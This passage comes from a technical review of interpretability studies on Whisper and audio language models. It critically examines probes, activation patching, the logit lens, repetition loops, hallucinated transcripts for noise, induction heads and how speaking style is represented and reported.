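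Testing only the sentences that Whisper got wrong also biases the results in favour of the patches. Suppose the speaker said "lice" but the decoder scores "rice" 0.3 higher, which makes the probabilities about 43% and 57% if no other word is likely. A small disturbance could easily reverse the order, and here every reversal counts as an improvement. In a sentence where Whisper had narrowly chosen the spoken word, the same disturbance might produce a contextual error. Patching the sentences that Whisper got right would show whether noise makes it rely more on the sound and less on the context.

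The table also doesn't show where the bias begins. If the 136 corrected errors are those that intervening in at least one half of Whisper could correct, then 120 of them could be corrected by intervening in either half alone.

White noise is a poor reference for this question. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that the counterfactual input in activation patching essentially defines the task. White noise lacks the words, voice and phones of "white lice", so a patch removes information about all three at once. White noise isn't neutral either, because Whisper often produces fluent text for recordings without speech.

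In the usual form of the method, described in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026), researchers run the model on a clean input and a corrupted version of it, then copy one activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. For "white lice", the clean input could be the same voice saying "lice" where the context doesn't favour "rice". If copying one component's activation from that recording brought back "lice", and activations from unrelated speech didn't, the component would be a much better candidate for the source of the bias. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026), a study of text models, uses this kind of control to separate the effect of a correct state from the effect of any different state.

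The experiment does show that Whisper often still had enough information to output the spoken word. A disturbance that contained no information about "lice" was enough to restore the word, so Whisper had not lost the difference between "lice" and "rice".

### Meaning in the encoder

Glazer and colleagues also looked for meaning in Whisper's encoder directly. They synthesised 50 words for each of 11 categories, such as fruits, clothing and countries, and trained linear probes to tell two categories apart. Average accuracy rose through the upper layers to 85.6% at the last one. (The paper gives the number of category pairs as 66 in one place and 47 in another, although 11 categories make 55.)

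The test words were probably not in the probe's training data, which matters because a probe could score well by memorising which words belong to which category. The paper describes held-out test sets and a consistent voice, and scores such as 93.3% and 96.7% fit a test on 30 of the 100 words in a pair. If each word has only one recording, holding out recordings also holds out words.

New words can still sound like old ones. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", and countries were the easiest category, averaging 91.2%. But academic subjects also share endings, such as "-ology", and averaged only 73.0%. Probes on a mel spectrogram, or on word spellings, would show how much of these results sound alone could explain.

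Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) controlled for sound much better in *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*. They used the encoder's vectors to match spoken sentences in one language with their translations in another. To prevent matches based on shared sounds, they paired English, French and German with Mandarin and Japanese and removed sentences with proper nouns and obvious loanwords. Retrieval remained far above chance in the last layers of Whisper-large-v2.

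Training on translation seems to be a large part of why Whisper's encoder can be used to retrieve translations. Shim and colleagues compared two similar recognisers, only one of which had been trained to translate. That one retrieved translations better, but the other could still retrieve some. Whisper's encoder therefore represents meaning, which makes Glazer and colleagues' explanation of the "rice" error more plausible but doesn't show that meaning caused the error.

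### Homophones

The French words *livre* ("book") and *livres* ("books") sound the same, so a recogniser can't choose the right spelling from the word's sound alone. In *les livres*, the plural article *les* shows which spelling is right. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 recordings with cues of this kind to find where recognisers bring them in.

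Their main method, value zeroing, sets the value vectors of the cue word's frames to zero within one layer. It then measures how much the output vectors of the target word change:

$$S_{\text{target} \leftarrow \text{cue}} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{n \in I} d\big(\tilde x_n,\ \tilde x_n^{\neg \text{cue}}\big)$$

where $I$ is the set of the target's frames, $d$ is the cosine distance, and $\tilde x_n^{\neg \text{cue}}$ is the vector computed without the cue. In two wav2vec 2.0 models tuned to transcribe French, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, which have no separate decoder, the cue contributed most in the middle layers. In Whisper-medium's encoder, it contributed little more than in an untrained network, except in a few of the last layers. It contributed much more in the decoder, where the target draws on the article that Whisper has already written.

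They then removed the cue, *les*. Silencing it in the recording hardly changed Whisper's confidence in *livres*, but blanking the written word in the decoder's input sharply reduced that confidence. For the models without a decoder, silencing *les* in the recording did reduce confidence.

Mohebbi and colleagues conclude that Whisper handles this kind of context mainly in the decoder. This result may be compatible with that of Glazer and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. When Mohebbi and colleagues silenced *les*, the decoder still had the correct written article, so the test couldn't show what the encoder would have contributed without it. Probes for singular and plural also improved through Whisper's encoder layers, and the gap between encoder and decoder narrowed in larger models. The largest model Mohebbi and colleagues tested was Whisper-medium, while Glazer and colleagues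 used Whisper-large-v3.

The same test would work on "white lice". Silencing "white" in the recording while keeping it in the text, and then doing the reverse, would show whether the "white" in the recording or the one in the text makes Whisper write "rice".

Extra context doesn't always resolve a homophone. *Mandarin Humorous Homophone Recognition and Disambiguation in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) added background information to Qwen3-ASR's prompt for sentences with puns. The error rate on the punning characters fell from 11.61% to 9.69% for near-homophones, but gains were limited for full homophones.

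### What else the probes found

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes for several other properties of the recordings and transcripts.

| Property | Part of Whisper | Best layer | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | Encoder | 25 | 94.6 |
| Clean or noisy recording | Encoder | 27 | 90.0 |
| One of four accents | Encoder | 22 | 97.0 |
| Speech or non-speech | Decoder | 10–28 | 100 |
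| Perfect or very poor transcript | Decoder | 22 | 93.4 |

The gender probe was more accurate than Qwen2-Audio's own answers, which were right 87.8% of the time. But the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled examples, so its higher accuracy doesn't prove that the language model failed to use information available to it.

The labels for noise come from LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" sections, which separate speakers by how many errors an earlier recogniser made on their recordings. Accent or speaking style can cause those errors as well as noise. The accent result is less certain than it looks, because an appendix gives 79.0% for layer 20 and 82.5% for layer 25. Accuracy would have to rise by 18 points within two layers and lose most of that gain within the next three. The appendix scores may come from a different test set.

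Whisper's transcripts alone may explain the perfect score for non-speech. Glazer and colleagues chose non-speech recordings that Whisper had transcribed as words, and probed the decoder's state at the last token, which reflects the text it has written. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) found that Whisper-large-v3 wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips in a collection of city noises. A classifier that used only the transcripts would be a useful baseline.

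The last probe separates transcripts without errors from those with the highest word error rates. Glazer and colleagues describe this as predicting hallucinations, but the high-error transcripts may contain ordinary mistakes. The probe reached 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. On Qwen2-Audio, it reached 70.2% for LibriSpeech and 83.6% for Common Voice.

### When a token is settled

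For the logit lens, Glazer and colleagues used 100 Common Voice recordings in each of six languages. In both models, the token that the decoder eventually writes had a low probability until about layer 20. Its probability then rose sharply and was high in the last three layers. They call a token saturated at the first layer from which it stays in first place:

$$l^* = \min\{\,l : \arg\max z^{l'} = \arg\max z^{L} \text{ for all } l' \ge l\,\}$$

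where $L$ is the last layer. Tokens tended to saturate earlier in Whisper than in Qwen2-Audio, even though Qwen2-Audio generally gave the final token a higher probability.

From about layer 25, the five leading candidates also sounded more like the final token. At most layers, Whisper's candidates were closer to the final token in both sound and meaning than Qwen2-Audio's, even though Qwen2-Audio contains a large language model. The next token to be written was often among Qwen2-Audio's top ten candidates from about layer 21, while in Whisper this began around layer 29.

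In Whisper's first layer, the top token has a probability of about 1, which then collapses. This is probably because Whisper uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute output probabilities, so an early state still resembles the token just read. A high probability in an early layer therefore doesn't mean that the model has already computed its final prediction. Low probabilities in the middle layers are also ambiguous, because the information may be present in a form that the output matrix can't decode.

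Later layers sometimes replace a correct phoneme prediction with a wrong one. De Cristofaro, Vietti and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Less Is More?* by applying the final layer's phoneme classifier to earlier layers of a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model, using 48 short recordings of Sardinian.

| Layer | Phoneme error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 24 (last) | 36.7 |
| 22 | 35.4 |
| 21 | 38.9 |
| 20 | 50.0 |
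| 19 | 66.1 |

In 53 cases, layer 22 or 23 had the right phoneme and the last layer changed or deleted it. De Cristofaro and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard phonetic detail in favour of more general patterns. But they also report that the number of correct phonemes fell steadily as they removed layers. The last layer must therefore correct more phonemes than it wrongly changes or deletes, and its higher error rate must come from extra phonemes it adds. With so few recordings, a difference of 1.3 points is small.

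### What the encoder lens shows

Glazer and colleagues ran the encoder lens on 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Whisper's output depended on which encoder layer they sent to the decoder.

| Encoder layers | Typical output |
|---|---|
| 0–22 | Nothing, or punctuation |
| 20–27 | Sometimes a fluent sentence that starts like the recording and then departs from it |
| 27–30 | Repetition loops, in about 60% of recordings |
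| 31–32 | A fluent transcript |

For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom."

Langedijk and colleagues had seen similar stages in Whisper-medium, which has 24 encoder layers. The first seven layers gave no text. The next few gave unrelated words, then long repetitive sentences, and layer 15 gave a nearly correct transcript. In one example, layers 15 to 19 gave "gadgets that are not news", layer 20 gave "not used", and layer 21 gave the spoken words, "not in use".

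Langedijk and colleagues warn against reading such a sequence as the encoder gradually working out the sentence, because earlier layers may represent the same information in a form the decoder wasn't trained to use. In that case, a loop at layer 30 shows how the decoder responds to unfamiliar input and is weak evidence of what layer 30 contains.

Results from Qwen2-Audio support this warning. According to Glazer and colleagues, it uses a frozen copy of the same encoder, yet it transcribed speech reliably from the last five layers. If the copy is exact, the vectors that make Whisper's decoder loop contain enough information for a good transcript. With earlier layers, Qwen2-Audio produced stock phrases. One of them, "Kids are talking by the door", appeared for 390 of the 400 recordings and may come from a dataset of acted emotions.

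Decoding from layer 29 can even work better than decoding from the last layer. When Shim and colleagues passed layer 29's output to Whisper-large-v2's decoder for Javanese, the character error rate fell from 41.3% to 36.1%. The last layer's transcripts contained more Indonesian words, while layer 29's stayed closer to the Javanese sounds. Using an earlier layer reduced both word and character error rates in five of the seven languages they tested.

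Removing layers from inside the encoder does less damage than stopping early, presumably because the last layers can still put the vectors into the form that the decoder expects. *Six Layers Less* (2026) removed, one at a time, the six layers that mattered least in Whisper-large-v3-turbo's encoder, and the average word error rate rose from 18.2% to 21.9%. Removing more than six made performance collapse. Recognisers that learn a new connection to a language model depend less on the top layers. In *On the Role of Encoder Depth* (2026), such systems lost at most 4 percentage points without the top one or two layers of Whisper's encoder.

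### Repetition loops

Whisper sometimes outputs the same phrase dozens or hundreds of times, for instance when a speaker switches languages or repeats a word. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 Japanese and English recordings prone to such loops. They patched the self-attention, cross-attention and feed-forward blocks of each decoder layer with activations from clean speech, and also tried ablation.

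Only patching cross-attention, which brings information from the encoder into the decoder, affected the repetition loops. Patching it in layer 23 stopped 76% of them, and patching it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Within layer 18, changing head 13 alone reduced repetition by 78.1%. Whisper's decoder has 640 cross-attention heads, so Glazer and colleagues describe the fault as highly localised.

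The contrast between cross-attention and the other blocks is good evidence that loops depend on how the decoder uses the audio. The evidence for the claim about one head is weaker. No whole number of the 102 recordings gives 78.1%, so the figure must measure something else or come from a smaller set. Glazer and colleagues also picked the head for its effect on these recordings and report no test on others. They give no word error rates after the change, on these recordings or on ordinary speech, so it is unclear whether the transcripts are accurate once the loops stop.

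It would also be unusual for one head to do this alone. *Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) found that many cross-attention heads align words with the audio, but no small set does so consistently.

Comparisons between recognisers suggest that the decoder contributes to repetitive loops. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) masked 30% of each recording and classified the words that recognisers added. Loops made up 86% of the added words for Whisper-small and 35% for Whisper-large-v3, but less than 2% for a wav2vec 2.0 model without a language model. Qwen3's recogniser produced almost no loops despite having a text decoder. Granite-Speech, which compresses the sound more heavily before passing it to a language model, produced them in about half of cases.

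### Text for recordings without speech

Aparin and colleagues reduced invented text by steering sparse features in Whisper's encoder. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang and colleagues masked self-attention heads in the decoder of Whisper-large-v3 and counted the clips of city noise for which the model produced any text.

| Heads masked | Clips with text (%) | Word errors, clean speech (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.97 | 2.12 |
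| 1 and 11 | 70.03 | 3.80 |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08 | 2.37 |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10 | 3.57 |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91 | 15.87 |

Three of 20 heads reportedly account for over 75% of the hallucinations. But each of the decoder's 32 layers has its own 20 heads, and the head numbers seem to refer to the same position in every layer. Masking three positions would then remove 96 of the 640 heads, and heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection.

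The effects of masking aren't additive either. Masking heads 1 and 11 together left more invented text than masking head 1 alone, so it makes little sense to attribute a share of the invented text to each head. Training worked better than masking. After five rounds of training on noise, with only those three heads in each layer free to change, Whisper wrote text for 15.5% of the clips and had a word error rate of 2.19% on clean speech.

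*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points instead to the feed-forward blocks. It trained adapters, which are small additions to Whisper's weights, to stop the model producing text when nobody is speaking. Adapters on attention alone never learned this, whatever their size, but adding adapters to the feed-forward blocks worked. The two studies used different training methods and recordings, so they don't settle which component causes the hallucinations. They do show that fixing a problem by changing one component is weak evidence that the component caused it.

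Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, remove directions instead of heads. They subtracted decoder states for noises that Whisper correctly left blank from states for noises that it transcribed, and found the main directions of these differences. With those directions as the rows of $B$, they change each state $h$ to

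$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(hB^\top)B$$

In Whisper-large-v3, removing four directions at decoder layer 28 reduced the share of new noise clips for which the model produced text from 44.3% to 1.5%. It did so by raising the probability that Whisper assigns to "no speech", which triggers its built-in filter. The filter also rejected 9.7% of real utterances in a development set, where the word error rate rose from 4.0% to 11.6%. Applying the change only when Whisper already gave "no speech" a probability of at least 5% kept the word error rate to 5.3%, but Whisper still produced text for 8.4% of the noise clips. The study's baselines don't include removing random directions, which would show how much of the effect depends on these four directions.

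### Heads that copy from speech

Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) use controls of that kind well in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*. To find out how a language model trained only on text can transcribe speech, they studied recognisers that join Whisper's encoder to a language model, where only the projector between them is trained.

The proposed explanation involves induction heads, which continue repeated sequences in text. If a text contains "white lice" and later "white", an induction head at the second "white" attends to the word that followed the first. In a recogniser, the speech serves as the first occurrence, so once the model has written "white", the head attends to the speech vectors for "lice".

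Fedorchenko and Alumäe identified these heads without using any speech. They gave each language model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly each head attended to the correct position in the first half. They then stopped the ten highest-scoring heads from attending to the speech. The table gives word error rates in per cent, with ranges over three training runs.

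| Language model | Unchanged | Ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6 | 7.1–8.3 | 3.3–3.6 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0 | 23.2–53.5 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4 | 3.9–5.5 | 3.1–3.4 |

The random heads came from the same layers, so general damage to those layers doesn't explain the errors. Fedorchenko and Alumäe chose the induction heads using only text, so they couldn't have picked them for their effect on the test recordings. However, the increase in errors for Ministral is small, and most of the heads that matter most for recognition were not among the induction heads.

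Another of their results is a warning about experiments on single heads. In Llama's layer 8, blocking head 8 raised the word error rate to between 45% and 56%. Blocking head 6 as well brought it back down to between 3.8% and 7.2%. The two heads read the same values from the speech but write them in nearly opposite directions, so together they act roughly like one head with the attention

$$a^{(8)} - \lambda\, a^{(6)}$$

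where $\lambda$ is about 0.8. Attention that both heads pay to irrelevant sound cancels out. Blocking only head 8 leaves head 6's output without anything to cancel it, and this does far more harm than losing both. The large effect of head 13 on Whisper's loops could likewise reflect a disturbed balance between heads, which patching heads in pairs would reveal.

Strengthening the induction heads should give the sound more weight relative to the language model's expectations. Fedorchenko and Alumäe multiplied the heads' output by 1.5 and tested the recognisers on noisy speech. The average word error rate fell from 41.9% to 39.9% with Llama and from 39.6% to 38.5% with Ministral, but rose from 66.9% to 67.4% with Gemma. Nearly all the improvement came from recordings in which background voices were as loud as the speaker.

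## Speaking style at each stage of an audio language model

A speech recogniser only has to output words, but an audio language model may have to answer a question about how someone said them. Expresso, a collection of recordings in which the same speakers read the same sentences in different styles, includes the forecast "Monday there's gonna be haze but Tuesday look for thunderstorms." The words are neutral, so a model can tell the whispered version from the laughing one only by the sound.

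Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, followed sentences like this through four models without altering the computation. The seven styles were confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispered. One of the models, the Whisper-large-v2 encoder, served as a reference. The others were Qwen2-Audio, which answers in text, Qwen2.5-Omni, which also generates speech, and Chroma, a dialogue system that answers in a cloned voice.

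### From the encoder to the last layer

For each layer, Koduru and colleagues averaged the vectors over each clip and trained a linear probe to identify the style. Expresso has only four speakers, so they trained on three and tested on the fourth, holding out each speaker in turn. The table gives accuracies in per cent, and chance is 14.3%.

| Stage | Whisper | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
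|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, best layer | 83.5 | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Projector | – | 78.5 | 81.3 | – |
| After the projector: first layer | – | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Middle layer | – | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Last layer | – | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |

In all four encoders, accuracy starts at around 50% and peaks in the top third of the layers. Even the first layer separates many of the styles, so chance is a low baseline.

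Koduru and colleagues conclude that the projector reorganises the information without destroying it. This is almost guaranteed in Qwen2-Audio, where they describe the projector as a single linear map from 1,280 to 4,096 dimensions. A linear probe on the projector's input can match any linear probe on its output, and the reverse also holds unless the map discards some directions. The drop from 82.0% to 78.5% probably happens inside the encoder, because the encoder's best layer is layer 20 but the projector receives the output of the last layer.

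After the projector, accuracy stays flat in Qwen2-Audio and declines slowly in Qwen2.5-Omni. A probe with a hidden layer gave nearly the same results at the 19 layers tested, so the decline doesn't seem to depend on using a linear probe.

*FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model called the Reasoner, which writes Chroma's text answers, and a separate backbone, which turns the Reasoner's states into speech codes. Koduru and colleagues probed the backbone and the small decoder after it, but not the Reasoner's 36 layers. The Chroma column therefore needs a different reading, because its drop to 57% and recovery to 80% describe the speech generator and provide little information about how Chroma arrives at a text answer.

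The paper suggests that style information collapses before it reaches the Reasoner and that the backbone partly reconstructs it from context. But the same sentences occur in every style, so the words can't indicate which style was used. The information must have reached the backbone through the Reasoner's states or through the reference recording that sets the target voice.

Other properties of the voice change differently across the layers. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, studied Gemma 4 12B, which has no audio encoder. A linear map turns every 40 milliseconds of waveform into a vector, and the language model's 48 layers process these vectors. Probes identified the speaker 99.7% of the time at layer 6, but only 1.6% of the time at layer 24. The score for the speaker's gender was 0.998 at both layer 8 and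 the last layer. A language model can thus lose the details that distinguish individual voices while keeping a broad category such as gender.

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) found that signs of pain were easiest to decode from the early encoder layers and harder to decode in deeper layers. Its layer analysis covers mainly Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio.

### Why CKA can be near 1 when a probe succeeds

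Koduru and colleagues also used CKA to compare each pair of styles, using vectors from the same sentences spoken by the same speakers in both styles. In Whisper, CKA was between 0.92 and 1.00 for all 21 pairs at every layer, even though a probe could identify the style with over 80% accuracy. They describe the representations as nearly identical in geometry, with style information still present.

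The step that subtracts the mean explains how both results can hold. Suppose that whispering adds the same vector to every sentence.

| Sentence | Default | Whispered |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Second | (1, 0) | (1, 5) |
| Third | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |

CKA first subtracts each style's own average, which is (1, 0) for the default style and (1, 5) for whispering. Both columns become (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so CKA is 1. A probe can still separate the styles perfectly using the second entry. CKA would still be 1 if whispering added 500 instead of 5. A CKA near 1 therefore means that the sentences are arranged similarly within each style, but it does not measure how far apart the styles are.

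Low CKA is also a poor measure of style information. In layers 20 to 31 of Chroma's encoder, CKA falls to between 0.03 and 0.06, yet the best probe there is less than two points more accurate than the best one on Whisper. Koduru and colleagues left the Reasoner's layers out of the Chroma analysis because CKA was between 0.98 and 1.0 throughout, but Whisper's results show that a probe might have succeeded there anyway.

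### What the models answer

Koduru and colleagues then asked each model to report what the person was saying and briefly describe the tone. The prompt gave example tones, including "whispering" and "laughing". They sorted the answers into 11 categories by keyword search. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the style.

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
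| Whispered | 1.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 |
| Laughing | 17.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 |
| Default | 54.2 | 66.6 | 28.6 |
| Enunciated | 46.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |
| Happy | 13.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| Sad | 3.8 | 30.4 | 1.7 |
| Confused | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Average | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

These averages are far below the probe accuracies, but the comparison favours the probe, which learned the seven styles from labelled examples, while the models answered in their own words. When Qwen2.5-Omni described the sad version of the forecast as "sleepy", the answer counted as wrong, though slow, quiet speech can sound sleepy. The keyword search also stops at the first match and checks for "calm", which counts as neutral, before "whisper", so it would label "a calm whisper" neutral.

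Chance is again too low a baseline for Qwen2-Audio and Chroma. The search has no category for "default" or "enunciated", so "neutral" presumably counts as correct for both styles. A model that always answered "neutral" would then average 28.6%, more than either Qwen2-Audio or Chroma. The whispered clips are the clearest evidence of a gap between the style information in a model and its answers. Qwen2-Audio almost never identified these clips, although the prompt suggested the right word and a probe could decode style from every layer of its language model.

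Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, compared answers with a fairer reference. They gave each model the transcript alone, the recording, or the transcript with a written note of the emotion or intonation. If $R$ is the share of each class that the model identifies, the recording recovers

$$\frac{R_{\text{audio}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}{R_{\text{transcript + note}} - R_{\text{transcript}}}$$

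of the possible improvement. With values of 0.3 for the transcript, 0.6 for the recording and 0.9 for the transcript with the note, recovery would be 50%.

On CREMA-D, a collection of acted emotional speech, recovery was 92% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 48% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On VESUS, another collection of emotional speech, no model exceeded 59%. In the most extreme case, DeSTA2.5-Audio had to tell questions from statements by their intonation. A linear probe on one of its late layers separated them perfectly, but the model answered "statement" every time.

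Some failures occur before the output. Peng and Nuchged also probed the audio encoders and compared them with untrained networks. At the projector, emotion probes did better than this baseline by 28 to 35 percentage points in the three models with Whisper-type encoders. In Phi-4-multimodal, which has a different encoder, probes on VESUS did worse than the baseline, so the language model received little usable information about the emotions in that dataset.

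When words and voice conflict, models tend to follow the words. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, tested 12 models on 2,000 synthetic recordings in which the words suggested one answer and the voice another. On average, 64% of the answers matched the words and 15% matched the voice.

### The leakage ratio

To measure whether answers depend on the words or the delivery, Koduru and colleagues introduced the leakage ratio. Let $\hat t$ be the tone category of an answer, $x$ the sentence and $e$ the style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is mutual information rescaled to run from 0 for unrelated labels to 1 for labels that determine each other. The leakage ratio is

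$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat t, e)}$$

Qwen2-Audio's two values are 0.2335 for the sentence and 0.0056 for the style, so its ratio is 0.2335 / 0.2391, or 97.7%. Qwen2.5-Omni's values are 0.1399 and 0.3740, which give a ratio of 27.2%. Chroma's ratio is 84.4%.

Koduru and colleagues call Qwen2-Audio 97.7% content-driven. This figure compares how strongly the model's answers depend on the words with how strongly they depend on speaking style. It is not the percentage of answers that depend on the words, and it doesn't show how strong either dependence is. The normalized mutual information (NMI) between the sentence and Qwen2-Audio's answer is 0.23, which means that the sentence only weakly predicts the answer. The two Qwen models differ mostly in their dependence on style, which is 67 times as large for Qwen2.5-Omni.

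The paper acknowledges that the ratio is biased towards 1 because there are far more sentences than styles. For example, suppose a model is given two clips of each of 1,000 sentences, ignores the recordings and answers "happy" or "neutral" at random. About half the sentences get the same answer twice, so knowing the sentence seems to remove half of the uncertainty about the answer. Knowing the style removes almost none, because each style has many clips. The leakage ratio is then close to 1, although the answers depend on neither the words nor the style.

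As a check, Koduru and colleagues sorted the sentences into seven clusters by their vocabulary, to match the seven styles.

| Model | Ratio with individual sentences | Ratio with seven clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.977 | 0.787 |
| Chroma | 0.844 | 0.318 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.272 | 0.020 |

The order of the models stays the same, but Chroma's ratio falls below one half, so the check doesn't support classing it as content-driven alongside Qwen2-Audio. The check doesn't settle Chroma's category either, because clusters based on vocabulary may reflect a sentence's topic more than its emotional tone.

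For 30.5% of sentences, Qwen2-Audio's answers gave all seven versions the same tone, compared with 19.9% for Chroma and 0.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma described the forecast as neutral and "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including whispering and laughing. Qwen2.5-Omni described the whispered forecast as whispering and the laughing one as happy.

The scoring may account for some of the apparent influence of words. The prompt also asked what the person was saying, so a quotation such as "Happy reading!" would count as a happy tone if the keyword search covered the whole answer.

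### Whether the training objective is the cause

Koduru and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two Qwen models to Qwen2.5-Omni's training to generate speech. They argue that the models have nearly identical encoders and similar language models, so the training objective must explain the difference.

The models differ in other ways too. According to the *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, the newer model starts from the Qwen2.5 language model, and one stage of its training included 300 billion tokens of audio data as well as images and video. Its encoder restricts attention to two-second blocks. Any of these changes could affect how the model answers questions about tone.

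The probe results don't fit well either with the explanation that generating speech encouraged the language model to preserve style. Style is harder to decode from the last layer of Qwen2.5-Omni, which generates speech, than from that of Qwen2-Audio (73.6% compared with 78.7%). The objective could still have taught the model to use style information, even if it didn't help preserve it.

Chroma is a more serious problem. According to the model card for FlashLabs' *Chroma-4B*, the Reasoner is based on Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, and Chen and colleagues kept it frozen while they trained the speech components, so learning to clone voices can't have made Chroma's text answers less sensitive to style. The Reasoner should also have kept any benefit from Qwen2.5-Omni's speech training, yet Chroma identified far fewer styles than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. Chroma's smaller size might explain this.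 Testing Qwen2.5-Omni-3B the same way would show whether the difference comes from size or from how Chroma uses the model.

The study can't identify the training objective as the cause, because it has only three models that answer questions and each pair differs in several ways. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same data, one with a speech-generation loss and one without.

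### The layer at which an attribute becomes readable

A probe can find information that the model's own output layer can't decode. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) instead used the logit lens, which tests whether a layer already favours the right output word. They gave three audio language models a recording and a prompt ending in words such as "The speaker's gender is". At each layer, they took the state at "is" and checked whether the correct label had a higher probability than the other labels. The information score $I_\ell$ is the share of recordings that pass this check at layer $\ell$.

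They summarised each curve by a critical layer, an average of the layer numbers weighted by how far the score exceeds a threshold slightly above chance:

$$\ell^* = \frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell\,\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell}, \qquad s_\ell = \max\left(0,\ I_\ell - \frac{1.2}{|Y|}\right)$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of labels. For gender, with two labels, the threshold is 0.6. If only layers 20 and 30 exceeded it, with scores of 0.7 and 0.9, their weights would be 0.1 and 0.3 and the critical layer would be 27.5. The critical layer is therefore a centre of mass, and nothing in particular has to happen there.

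The next table gives the critical layers, with the accuracy of the final predictions in brackets.

| Model | Gender | Language | Animal sound | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2 | 23.9 (85%) | 26.2 (92%) | 27.5 (19%) | 28.8 (34%) |
| Qwen-Audio | 25.6 (67%) | 28.0 (89%) | 29.0 (68%) | 30.9 (43%) |
| Qwen2-Audio | 24.4 (86%) | 28.6 (90%) | 28.2 (89%) | 29.9 (64%) |

In all three models, gender has the earliest critical layer and emotion has the latest. This is compatible with the flat probe curve for speaking style in Qwen2-Audio, because the probe uses vectors from the sound, where style is available as soon as the language model receives them, whereas the lens uses the state just before the answer, where the information also has to be in the form of an output word.

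Yang and colleagues report that information rises with depth when the model's final prediction is right, but peaks and then falls when it is wrong. Much of this pattern follows from grouping the recordings by whether the final prediction was right. The information score at the last layer is the model's accuracy, so it has to be 1 for the correct group and 0 for the incorrect group. Even chance-level accuracy in the middle layers would produce a fall in the incorrect group. Only a peak well above chance would suggest that the model represented the right answer and then lost it.

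They also found that models tended to be more accurate on attributes with earlier critical layers, and suggest that this is because later layers have more chance to refine the information. The correlation was −0.75 in DeSTA2. In the other two models it was significant only when gender was excluded, which leaves nine points from three attributes and three prompts. The attributes differ in difficulty and number of labels, so the correlation is weak evidence that resolving an attribute early makes a model more accurate.

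In the last few layers, information scores were usually higher at the word "is" in the prompt than at the word before it, such as "gender". When Yang and colleagues stopped the final position from attending to the sound, accuracy usually fell markedly. The models therefore seem to retrieve much of the information directly from the sound just before they answer.

### Separating the sound from the prompt

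A lens may favour the right word for reasons unrelated to the recording. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by replacing only the waveform and keeping the question and answer options the same. The study used 140 clips from the audio test MMAU and the 48-layer language model inside Qwen3-Omni. For each question, the model received the real clip, a mismatched clip of the same category or silence.

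They applied the logit lens at the audio positions and recorded the best rank that each option's first token reached at any position and layer within a band. The option with the best rank counted as the prediction. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, where chance is 25%.

| Layers | Real clip | Mismatched clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
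| Late | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

The real clip has its largest advantage over silence in the middle layers, at 18.2 points. Fan and colleagues conclude that this is where the signal from the sound separates most cleanly from expectations based on the text. Its advantage over the mismatched clip, however, is only 7.8 points in the middle layers and 22.6 in the late layers. The mismatched clip is the better control, because silent inputs had fewer positions, so a word had fewer chances to rank well. Swapping the clips shows that the sound affects what the lens finds in the middle layers, but not that the effect is strongest there.

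The silent condition also can't measure an expectation based on the printed options, because the question and options come after the sound and can't affect the states at the audio positions. The 38% for silence in the early layers must instead reflect the lens's bias towards certain words, whatever the recording contains.

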